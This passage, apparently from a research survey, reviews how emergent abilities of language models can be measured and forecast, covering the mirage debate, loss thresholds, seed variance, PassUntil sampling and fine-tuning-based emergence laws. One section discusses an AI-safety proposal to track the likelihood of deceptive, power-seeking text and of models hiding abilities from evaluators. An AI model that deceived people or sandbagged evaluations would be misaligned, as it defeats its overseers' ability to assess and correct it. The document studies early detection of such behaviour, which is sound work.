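Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this by measuring pass@64 before training. The experiment used six differently prepared versions of each of three small language models, and the task was to apply sequences of two operations to strings of digits. The nine versions with a pass@64 above zero all improved, though one was already at 96% and gained only 3 percentage points. Eight of the nine versions at zero stayed there. The ninth, a version of Gemma-3-1B, rose to 47.6% success on a single attempt. Qu later found that, before training,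 this version could solve six of the 2,000 training problems in 64 attempts each, but none of the 150 held-out problems.

As a warning sign, a nonzero pass@64 therefore had no false alarms and one miss. Testing the component skills worked much worse. Three versions had mastered both operations separately but never combined them successfully before training, and two of these learned nothing. Three others failed almost every separate test of one operation, yet improved by 17 to 39 percentage points. These are toy tasks, but the study does include runs in which the ability never appeared. (Later sections discuss how to estimate success rates too small to observe directly.)

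A low score on single attempts is a poor guide to how much a model will gain from reinforcement learning. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two checkpoints of an OLMo model that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. A checkpoint from late in pretraining scored 2.5% but gained an average of 79.5 points in 500 steps, whereas a very early checkpoint gained 0.4. Pretraining had made the model far more ready to learn the task without improving its score. A short training run can reveal this readiness, but only by creating the ability the evaluator wants to detect.

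### Signals during the plateau

Researchers can also look for changes in how a model reasons while its reward is flat. Abdulsalam and colleagues classified every step their small model wrote. Valid combined steps began to increase around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500, which explains the late gains on the hardest problems. Counting unfamiliar steps alone would have been misleading. A comparison model trained only on its own successful attempts also produced many steps outside the basic rules, but most were invalid and its performance leveled off. The researchers could separate valid steps from invalid ones only because they knew every rule and could check each step.

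Evidence from inside language models is mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was near zero at the first few checkpoints and rose steadily through training. But the researchers selected these features because their link started near zero and ended high, so some rise was guaranteed. By contrast, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) attributes the improvement in arithmetic to changes in the model's final outputs, not in how it represents reasoning errors internally.

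Huang and colleagues tracked reward in their small transformer alongside an internal measure, which was how often the model's strongest attention fell on the correct next operation. When the model trained only on 5-step problems, both rose to high levels. Both stayed nearly flat when it trained only on 15-step or 45-step problems, so the internal measure did not falsely indicate a gain in runs where the ability did not appear.

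## Benchmark jumps between model sizes and the choice of metric

Most of the plateaus described so far occur while a single model trains, but the public argument about emergence began with plots that compare models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected such plots for five families of language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. They plotted each model's score on a task against its training compute, usually with a few worked examples in the prompt. Using the definition given earlier, they counted an ability as emergent if scores stayed near chance up to some scale and then rose well above it.

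### How many tasks jumped

On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion.

To find out how common such jumps were, two members of the team classified 210 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection contributed by many researchers. They classified 67 tasks as emergent, 58 as improving smoothly, 45 as staying near chance for every model, and 40 as fitting none of these groups. They judged "near chance" by eye. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task jumped. Arithmetic is the best-known example, but a fairly low share of arithmetic tasks jumped.

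The lists also give a rough idea of how often a plateau ends. Before PaLM, every model had stayed near chance on 87 of the tasks. At least one PaLM model beat chance on 42 of these, so predicting improvement on each of the 87 would have been right about half the time. The 45 tasks on which no PaLM model beat chance include the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the forerunner of the ARC-AGI benchmarks.

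People can also misjudge the cause of a plateau. When GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. PaLM later beat chance on the test at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed. But performance depends on more than size. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks that the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models had failed, although it was smaller and used less training compute.

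### Why exact match rises late

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose that a correct answer has *L* tokens and that a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of an exact match is then the product of these probabilities:

exact match ≈ *p*ᴸ

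The average number of wrong tokens is *L*(1 − *p*), which falls in a straight line as *p* rises. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Probability that each token is right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Going from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two errors per answer and adds less than 3 points to the score. Going from 0.7 to 0.9 also removes two errors but adds 32 points.

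To connect this with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters *N*. Since the loss is −log *p*,

loss = (*N*/*c*)^α, *p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α) and exact match ≈ exp(−*L*(*N*/*c*)^α)

where *c* is a positive constant and α is negative. Nothing in these formulas changes abruptly at any particular size, yet the score stays near zero for small models and then climbs steeply. Small test sets exaggerate the effect. With 100 questions, a model in the table's top row has about a 91% chance of scoring exactly zero.

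The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If a model's errors cluster so that each answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong, exact match equals *p* whatever the answer's length. The derivation also assumes that *p* rises smoothly. Average loss over a large body of text falls smoothly as models grow, but loss on the answers to one task may not. The formula therefore shows how steady improvement could produce a jump, but experiments are needed to determine whether it caused a particular one.

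### Removing jumps and creating them

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped at the largest sizes. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer. On this measure, the models improved steadily with size.

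They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models scored above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as *p*ᴸ predicts. This is good evidence that the scoring produced the apparent jump in arithmetic. But the experiment covered only four models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so it could have missed a sharp change at a size in between.

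For BIG-bench, Schaeffer and colleagues relied mostly on published results. They used an existing emergence score, essentially the full range of a curve divided by its typical step from one model size to the next. A curve that goes 0, 1, 2, 60 scores 60, while one that goes 0, 20, 40, 60 scores 3. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence. In hand-labeled data from Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, more than 92% of the BIG-bench jumps appeared under exact match or a multiple-choice metric that counts only the model's top option. That percentage would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-bench tasks that use those two metrics.

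Some jumps could also be due to chance. About 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families give 88,000 possible curves, and noise may make a few of them look abrupt.

Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the pictures with error below a fixed cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got similar jumps in classifying handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network got every image in a group right. These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump by itself, but not that scoring rules produced the jumps seen in language models.

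Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on correct answers improved across small LaMDA models while accuracy stayed near chance. But they doubted that scoring explained everything, because three tasks still showed jumps under scores that give partial credit for overlapping words. Schaeffer and colleagues weakened this objection with simulations showing that two of those scores, BLEU and ROUGE, are very sensitive to small changes in the error rate. On three tasks, however, the loss curve itself bent visibly at the model size where accuracy began to rise sharply, and this result is harder to dismiss.

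Public accounts of the mirage argument went further than the evidence. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer said the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* says language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some of the reported examples appear to be mirages.

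### A threshold in pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for jumps that better scoring would not remove. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens of the same mixture.

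Du and colleagues plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. On 12 benchmarks, models with the same loss performed about equally well, so a small model with long training could match a larger model with less training.

On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. These four were MMLU and C-Eval, multiple-choice exams in English and Chinese respectively, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

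To test the mirage argument, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous proxies. The probability of the correct option stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached the same threshold. The other proxy was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make several of LaMDA's jumps disappear. For one question, it is

Brier score = Σⱼ (*q*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ)²

where *q*ⱼ is the probability the model gives to option *j*, and *y*ⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better, and this score did improve before the threshold.

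Du and colleagues explained how that improvement can occur without a model getting better at answering the questions. A model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 0 on a quarter of four-option questions and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model's score is twice as good, although neither model's answer depends on the question. Only a score below 0.75 is better than guessing.

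Du and colleagues argue that the same problem affects the LaMDA results. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options, as Du and colleagues inferred from the size of the published values, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks plotted. Wei and colleagues had earlier found something similar on three multiple-choice tasks. Larger models gave higher average log-probabilities to both right and wrong options, and the two separated only around the size where accuracy rose. A graded score can therefore improve smoothly because a model is becoming less overconfident, even if the model is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

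Above the threshold that Du and colleagues found, scores rose gradually from chance rather than jumping. They also didn't apply graded scores to GSM8K, where a model must get through several reasoning steps to reach an exact answer, so *p*ᴸ could explain much of the plateau there. The threshold loss of 2.2 doesn't carry over to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens. The threshold would also have been hard to predict, because the 28 smaller models all scored close to chance on these four benchmarks and their scores didn't indicate where it lay.

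### Training runs that split into successes and failures

Most plots of this kind show one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small transformers at each size, varying only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of runs that did well and one of runs that did badly.

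On a counting task with 250 runs per model size, the curve for one seed jumped suddenly as models grew, while the curve for another was nearly straight. The same data could therefore support opposite conclusions about whether performance changes suddenly or steadily with size.

The average can hide this. Suppose a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores 0%, and the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises fairly smoothly, from 9% to 27%, 63% and 81%, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 90% between the second and third sizes. No run scores near 27% or 63%. In the addition experiment, too, the average and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually while the most common result jumped.

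To check whether exact match had created the two clusters, Zhao and colleagues used a continuous error score. For each test sum, they took the highest loss on any token of the answer, and they averaged these losses over all the sums. A small change in a model's token probabilities changes this score only slightly, but the results still formed clusters. So in this experiment, the runs did differ in whether they had learned to handle longer numbers.

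There was also a sudden change at a much smaller size, when models reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Some runs began to succeed there, though most still failed. Someone who trained only one model of each size would probably have overestimated the minimum size for this ability. Repeating small runs could therefore give earlier warning. If a tenth of runs at some size succeed, 20 runs have an 88% chance of including at least one success. But the compute needed for repeated runs rises quickly with model size, and a single large run could still either succeed or fail.

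Retraining large models hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with pretrained Qwen2.5 language models. They randomized the final attention layer and output layer of the 0.5-billion-parameter model, then trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did 80 runs for each mixture. When 5% of the data was MMLU, most runs scored near zero, which is worse than guessing, because they didn't give valid answers. At 10%, some runs stayed near zero and others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, every run scored around the level of guessing or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was already reliable at 10%.

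For the smaller model at 10%, the loss on MMLU answers also split into clusters (a statistical test rejected a single cluster, *p* < 0.001), while the loss on the training data formed only one. But the MMLU clusters differed mainly in whether the models had learned to answer in the required format, which is a modest skill. Format could also explain part of the MMLU threshold that Du and colleagues found. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because they saw steady improvement on a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, and GSM8K is not multiple-choice.

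### Random arrival and sparse attention

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that luck also matters in ordinary pretraining. They studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. They tested abilities such as repeating a string and continuing a numbered list, and counted an ability as present when the model's most probable next token was correct.

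Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat the string, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. The step at which a model learned it varied widely between seeds, but larger models learned it earlier on average. This could explain some jumps between sizes, because if all models train for the same number of steps, a larger one is more likely to learn the skill before training stops.

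The improvement was still abrupt when measured with a graded score. The probability of the correct token stayed very small, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart. But a sharp rise in probability doesn't rule out earlier gains, because an increase from 0.01% to 1% would look very small as a raw probability, whereas log-probability would show it as a hundredfold gain.

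Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps to sparse attention patterns, in which a head attends to a few relevant tokens and largely ignores the rest. They took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that had an ability and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the difference in performance. They had chosen these heads because each one raised the probability of the right answer when inserted alone, so some improvement was likely. Still, the size of the effect suggests that attention was the main thing missing. (Transplanted attention also shortened plateaus in the small transformers and the biography model discussed earlier.)

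In another experiment, small transformers had to compute several parities at once, each from 3 of 16 input bits. The loss fell in steps, and the researchers found that one of these drops occurred as two attention heads learned to attend to the bits for one of the parities. With 32 input bits, the models learned almost nothing in 10,000 training steps unless each parity used only one bit or all 32. When the researchers pushed attention toward the right positions, the models learned almost immediately, both on this task and on another with much longer inputs. A longer input can thus make a model look completely incapable even when the calculation is easy for it.

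These are elementary skills in models with under a billion parameters. Each main test also used a single prompt, because different prompts for the same skill produced jumps at different times. A benchmark that averages over many prompts would therefore show a smoother curve.

### When the threshold is what matters

Even when a smooth rise in *p* fully explains a jump, the jump may matter to the person using the model. If a task has ten steps and a single mistake ruins it, then under the same assumptions as before, raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 99% raises the success rate from 35% to 90%. That could make an unusable system useful. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want from a model, and that human judgments may themselves have thresholds.

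The relevant threshold also depends on the consequences of failure. At 90% per step, someone who can recognize a correct result and makes five independent attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. At 70% per step, a single attempt succeeds only 2.8% of the time, but a hundred attempts give a 94% chance. An exact-match score from single attempts would therefore rise too late to serve as a warning for tasks that are easy to retry and check, though it may be the right measure for tasks that allow only one attempt.

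### Which claims are compatible

The main findings on the two sides are compatible. The scoring method explains much of the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic, and Schaeffer and colleagues allow that other abilities may appear abruptly. The splits in addition and MMLU and the jumps in Pythia remained under every output measure the researchers tried, although each team tried only one or two graded measures. An average over many runs or prompts can also be smooth even when the result for each one changes suddenly.

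None of this makes a smooth curve a forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues chose edit distance after the arithmetic jump was already well known, and they didn't use the smaller models to predict the largest one. Wei and colleagues saw the loss improving before accuracy did on all six tasks they examined, but they could not tell from it at what size accuracy would rise. (Attempts to predict accuracy from log-probabilities come next.)

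They had also picked those six tasks because accuracy eventually jumped, and they did not report the same analysis for the 45 tasks that stayed flat. Du and colleagues cite work by Xia and colleagues in which loss on the correct option improved smoothly on almost all the BIG-bench tasks studied. Because this improvement appears on nearly every task, it can't distinguish the tasks that are about to jump from the rest.

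## Forecasting an ability from token probabilities, repeated sampling and fine-tuning

A rising log-probability could still serve as a warning if developers knew how to read it. In 2022, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, proposed using it to anticipate dangerous behavior in a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in what AI systems can do. The post cited seven BIG-bench tasks on which scores had jumped with model size while the log-likelihood of the correct answers (their log-probability, adjusted for length) had risen smoothly. Developers could also track the log-likelihood of text that shows deception, power-seeking or situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it. If it was rising, they could test countermeasures before any model wrote such text unprompted.

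### Objections to watching log-likelihood

All seven tasks in the post had already jumped. One commenter asked whether anyone could tell their smooth curves, without labels, from those of tasks that had stayed flat. If not, the signal would raise an alarm for nearly everything models gradually learn to imitate. The smooth BIG-bench curves that Xia and colleagues found support this objection. The post also gave no threshold for predicting a jump.

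Another commenter pointed out that the probability of a behavior can rise just because a model is writing better. Suppose that, from one model to the next, the probability of a deceptive reply rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and that of an equally fluent honest reply rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The log-likelihood of the deceptive reply has gone up by 2.3, but the honest reply is still ten times as likely. In the data from Wei and colleagues, the probabilities of right and wrong answers also both rose before they separated. The difference between the two log-likelihoods is a better measure, though it depends on which honest reply the evaluator picks.

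The writers claimed only that the direction of the trend can show whether a behavior will eventually appear, not exactly when. A flat trend can also mislead, because the prompt may be the cause. On a BIG-bench task called Web of Lies, models of every size scored about 50% with the standard prompt. With prompts that included worked reasoning, scores rose smoothly with size from about 45% to about 100%. For something as complicated as hiding abilities from evaluators, it also isn't obvious which text to score.

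A commenter more sympathetic to the proposal replied that a forecaster could also use other information, such as the definition of success, the length of the answers and how much a model's probabilities vary between questions. The commenter suggested a fair test in which someone predicts the unseen scores of large models from smaller ones. Researchers have since run similar experiments.

### How the right answer can gain probability and still lose

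Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point at which multiple-choice scores become hard to predict. They tested five model families on twelve benchmarks and followed each question through four quantities:

1. the log-probability of the right option, out of everything the model could write;
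2. the probability itself;
3. the right option's share of the total probability given to the listed options;
4. accuracy, which counts only the top option.

The researchers measured how closely each quantity followed training compute within a model family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right option had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Converting the log-probability to a probability doesn't change the order of the models, so the rank correlations stayed the same. Dividing that probability by the total for the listed options cut the proportion of questions above 0.75 to about 40%, and accuracy followed compute even less closely. The Brier score, a graded measure, followed compute no more closely than the right option's share of the total did.

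The division does so much damage because it brings in the wrong options. In this invented example, the rest of each model's probability goes to text that isn't one of the four options:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right option | 10% | 20% |
| Wrong option B | 8% | 30% |
| Wrong option C | 6% | 8% |
| Wrong option D | 4% | 2% |
| Right option's share of the four | 36% | 33% |
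| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Marked | Right | Wrong |

The probability of the right option has doubled, and the loss on it has fallen from 2.3 to 1.6. But the larger model also assigns a much higher probability to option B than the smaller one did, so it gets the question wrong. Someone who tracked only the right option would have predicted an improvement.

A bigger test doesn't solve the problem, because shifts of probability between wrong options don't cancel out. A shift matters only if a wrong option is probable enough to be chosen over the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for every wrong option on every question. They found that right and wrong options tend to gain probability together, but for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They left open whether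 such trends would be accurate enough to extrapolate. The right option is certain to be chosen once it has more than half of the probability, but the model is already answering correctly by then, so this threshold gives no advance warning.

### Sampling until an attempt succeeds

Tasks with open answers have no listed wrong options, but token probabilities don't reveal the success rate there either. Many different programs may solve the same coding problem. Even a single answer can have several spellings in tokens: GPT-4's vocabulary allows "123" as one token, two or three. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, therefore measured success directly, with a method called PassUntil. The model attempts a question again and again until *r* attempts have passed, and if that takes *K* attempts,

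estimated success rate = *r*/*K*

They set *r* as low as 1 or 2 and capped *K* at a large number such as 100,000. This let them detect success rates of around 1 in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

Lower success rates take more attempts to measure. Reaching *r* successes takes *r*/*p* attempts on average, where *p* is the true success rate, and the relative error of the estimate is roughly 1/√*r*. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a single success takes about 100,000 attempts and gives only a rough idea of the rate. An estimate accurate to within about 10% needs about 100 successes, or ten million attempts.

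Stopping after very few successes also biases the estimate upward, since a lucky pass on the hundredth attempt counts as a 1% success rate. For a true rate of 1 in 100,000, the average estimate is about 11 times too high with *r* = 1 and twice too high with *r* = 2. With *r* = 1, rarer successes are overestimated by a larger factor, which inflates the weakest models' results most and flattens the trend. Using (*r* − 1)/(*K* − 1) as the estimate removes the bias, but *r* must be at least 2.

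To turn measured rates into a forecast, Hu and colleagues used a formula of the same form as the one behind the mirage argument. With *N* parameters and positive constants *c* and α,

success rate ≈ exp(−*cN*^(−α)), and therefore log(−log(success rate)) = log *c* − α log *N*

If measured success rates fit this formula, log(−log(success rate)) plotted against log *N* is a straight line. With α = 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase in size halves −log(success rate). If a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, models 10, 100 and 1,000 times larger succeed 0.3%, 6% and 23% of the time. A test of 100 single attempts would probably record no successes for the two smallest of these four models.

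Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, fitted the formula to them and predicted the success rates of a model with 2.4 billion. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, they predicted 5.987% and measured 5.990%, a relative error of 0.05%. Their other three predictions had relative errors of 1.7%, 2.9% and 19%. All four came from fitting each question separately, with help from the loss on reference answers for questions that small models hardly ever solved. Fitting the average success rate instead gave errors of about 9% to 21%. These results are good, but they extrapolate only a short distance, to a model 1.6 times as large as the biggest one in the fit that used about 2.6 times the compute.

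### Curves that bend upward

The straight line failed on a set of eight BIG-bench tasks that test in-context learning with deliberately unusual patterns. On five of them, success accelerated as models grew, so a forecast from the smaller models would have been too low, which is the more dangerous error for safety purposes.

Hu and colleagues ruled out one natural explanation, that these tasks need several reasoning steps. They proved that if each step follows the formula, the success rate of the whole chain bends the other way, because the hardest step increasingly limits it. They suggest that a model contains several circuits that can solve the task and that the best one determines its success. In an invented example, one circuit has success rates of 0.012%, 0.034% and 0.08% at three increasing model sizes. A second circuit is useless in the smallest model, matches the first in the middle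 one and reaches 4.1% in the largest. A forecast based only on the two smaller models would be 0.08% for the largest, about 50 times too low.

A formula with two circuits matched the measured curves better than the straight line did, but it has more adjustable parameters, and Hu and colleagues fitted it afterwards. They call their support for the explanation superficial and don't claim they can forecast such tasks.

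### What a run of failures rules out

On the other three tasks, one or both of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Such a result still limits how high the success rate can be. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound, at 95% confidence, of about

*p* ≤ 3/*n*

If a model fails all 100,000 attempts at a question, its success rate on that question is probably below 3 in 100,000. A hundred failures rule out only rates above about 3%. In the DELTA experiment, a model failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 problems. This puts an upper bound of about 0.023% on its average success rate, but its rate on any one of those problems could have been as high as 2.3%.

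The bound doesn't say whether the rate is just under the limit or zero, so it can't show a trend. Two models that both fail 100,000 times could differ by a factor of a thousand. It also applies only to the prompt, tools and sampling settings of the test. And collecting that many failures is practical only when attempts are cheap and a program can check them. If each attempt at a long task costs a dollar, 100,000 failures on one question cost $100,000. (A later section covers ways to break dangerous tasks into milestones that models reach more often.)

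### Moving the jump to weaker models

Another way to get a signal from a model that always fails a task is to fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) compared fine-tuned models with models given a few examples in their prompt. The fine-tuned models rose above chance at an earlier stage of pretraining, and fine-tuning on more examples moved that point earlier still. A forecaster can measure how the point moves with the number of examples, then extrapolate to where it should be for a model given almost none.

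Snell and colleagues describe a task score as a floor followed by a straight climb:

score = *B* + *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0)

where *L* is the model's pretraining loss, *B* is the floor and *A* is the slope of the climb. *E* is the loss at which the score leaves the floor. Their emergence law describes how *E* depends on the number of fine-tuning examples *D*:

*E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)^α + *C*

They fit all these constants at once to the scores of many fine-tuned checkpoints, then set *D* to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. With invented values of *k* = 0.01, α = 2 and *C* = 1.8, scores start to rise above chance at a loss of 2.28 with 1,000 fine-tuning examples, 2.01 with 100, and 1.83 with five examples in a prompt. A developer whose best model has a loss of 1.95 would see only chance-level scores when prompting it, but could fine-tune it and its earlier checkpoints to predict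 that the ability will appear in prompted models at a loss of 1.83.

Snell and colleagues mainly tested the law on OpenLLaMA, a family of open language models. They fitted it to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and predicted when scores would start to rise in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. They counted a prediction as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true loss. They also discarded the latest checkpoints to see how far ahead the method still worked. Besides MMLU and GSM8K, they used CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, and CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognize grammatical sentences.

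| Task | Predicted loss | Actual loss | How far ahead, in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.9 times |

Loss falls during training, so three of the predictions were slightly early. On CoLA, the ability arrived before the forecast said it would.

The margin of 0.1 nats is generous. Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 13 and 34 billion parameters differ by that much, so a forecast counted as successful could be wrong by a factor of about 2.6 in model size. That is more than the lead time on two of the tasks.

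The forecasts also depend heavily on having enough data. Snell and colleagues repeated the fit 72 times with some of the checkpoints or fine-tuning results removed, and 26 of the fits missed by more than 0.1 nats. On CommonsenseQA, removing only the last checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. The method's 90% confidence interval did not reveal the problem, because the whole interval was 0.86 to 1.80 nats from the true value.

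The method's false alarm rate is unknown because larger models were already known to have learned all four tasks. The formula also predicts when prompted models will learn any task that fine-tuning improves, even if they never learn it. Snell and colleagues made one forecast that went beyond known results, on APPS, a hard programming benchmark where LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16% of problems on the first attempt. They predicted that scores would start to climb at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because Meta's largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion.

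They don't know why fine-tuning moves the jump. It may bring out an ability the model already has, or it may help the model learn a new one faster. Changing the number of examples in the prompt did not meaningfully move the jump on MMLU, while even a very restricted update to the weights worked about as well as full fine-tuning. They also warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

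### Predicting large models from small ones

Much of the recent evidence on proxies comes from research on a commercial problem, which is how developers can tell which training data will produce the best large model before they pay to train it. Researchers judge a proxy by its decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs for which results from small models correctly predict which dataset will produce the better large model. Random guessing would give a decision accuracy of about 50%.

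Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. When they ranked the datasets by the accuracy of models with 150 million parameters, about 80% of pairs were in the same order as for the largest models. When they used the average probability of the right answer instead of accuracy, models trained with only 0.01% of the largest models' compute were enough to order more than 80% of pairs correctly on benchmarks including MMLU and HumanEval. This change raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from around chance to about 80% on two coding benchmarks, but made almost no difference on two math benchmarks.

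The total probability of all the options, right and wrong, predicted about as well as the probability of the right one. This suggests that at small sizes the proxy mostly detects whether a model has seen text on the subject, not whether it can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Accuracy tended to become the better predictor when the small models used more than about a tenth of the target compute, so the proxy is most useful well below that level.

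Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, studied reasoning tasks, on which small models often score close to zero. They argue against measuring a small model's loss on a benchmark's official answers, because those answers look unlike ordinary text. Their method, rBridge, instead measures the small model's loss on reasoning written out by a leading model. Each token counts more if the leading model assigned it a higher probability, which is meant to give reasoning steps more weight than formatting.

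The study used a model with 1 billion parameters to predict the scores of one with 13 billion at the same points in training, on six benchmarks. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the larger model's scores that a fitted curve explains, and the error is measured on checkpoints left out of the fit.

| Measured on the small model | Average R² | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
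| Accuracy | 0.304 | 3.7 |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 0.290 | 5.1 |
| Edit distance | 0.375 | 3.4 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.194 | 303 |
| Loss on the benchmark's own answer | 0.485 | 5.2 |
| Loss on a leading model's reasoning | 0.867 | 1.5 |
| rBridge | 0.874 | 1.4 |

The 303-point error arose because some fitted curves predicted scores far outside the 0 to 100 range. Nearly all the improvement came from scoring written-out reasoning, with little from the weighting. But the forecaster needs the larger model's scores to fit the curve, and most of the checkpoints left out lay between ones in the fit, so Koh and colleagues mainly tested whether the proxy can fill gaps in a known curve. In a harder test, they applied the fitted curves to models trained on different data. Errors were below 1.5 points on four benchmarks, but on CommonsenseQA the curves predicted 54% when the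 true score was 45%. For choosing between datasets, rBridge reached a decision accuracy of 80.8% and needed 100 to 733 times less compute than other measures to do equally well.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, found that rBridge works poorly for comparing models from different developers. They tested 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks in subjects such as competition math and graduate-level science. The rank correlation between rBridge and the models' benchmark scores was 0.33, about the same as the 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text.

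Patel and colleagues' own method also runs each model over an expert solution, but it records more than the loss. At every token, it measures such things as the model's uncertainty and whether the expert's token is among the model's five most probable. Ten measures and eight ways of weighting the tokens give 80 proxies. A ranking formula that combined them reached a correlation of 0.81 on benchmarks left out of the fitting. The best single proxy, chosen in the same way, reached 0.54. However, most of the 18 models had contributed to each fit, so the result is weaker evidence about entirely new models. On the DataDecide models, one of the proxies achieved a decision accuracy above 85% with about 0.001% of the target compute.

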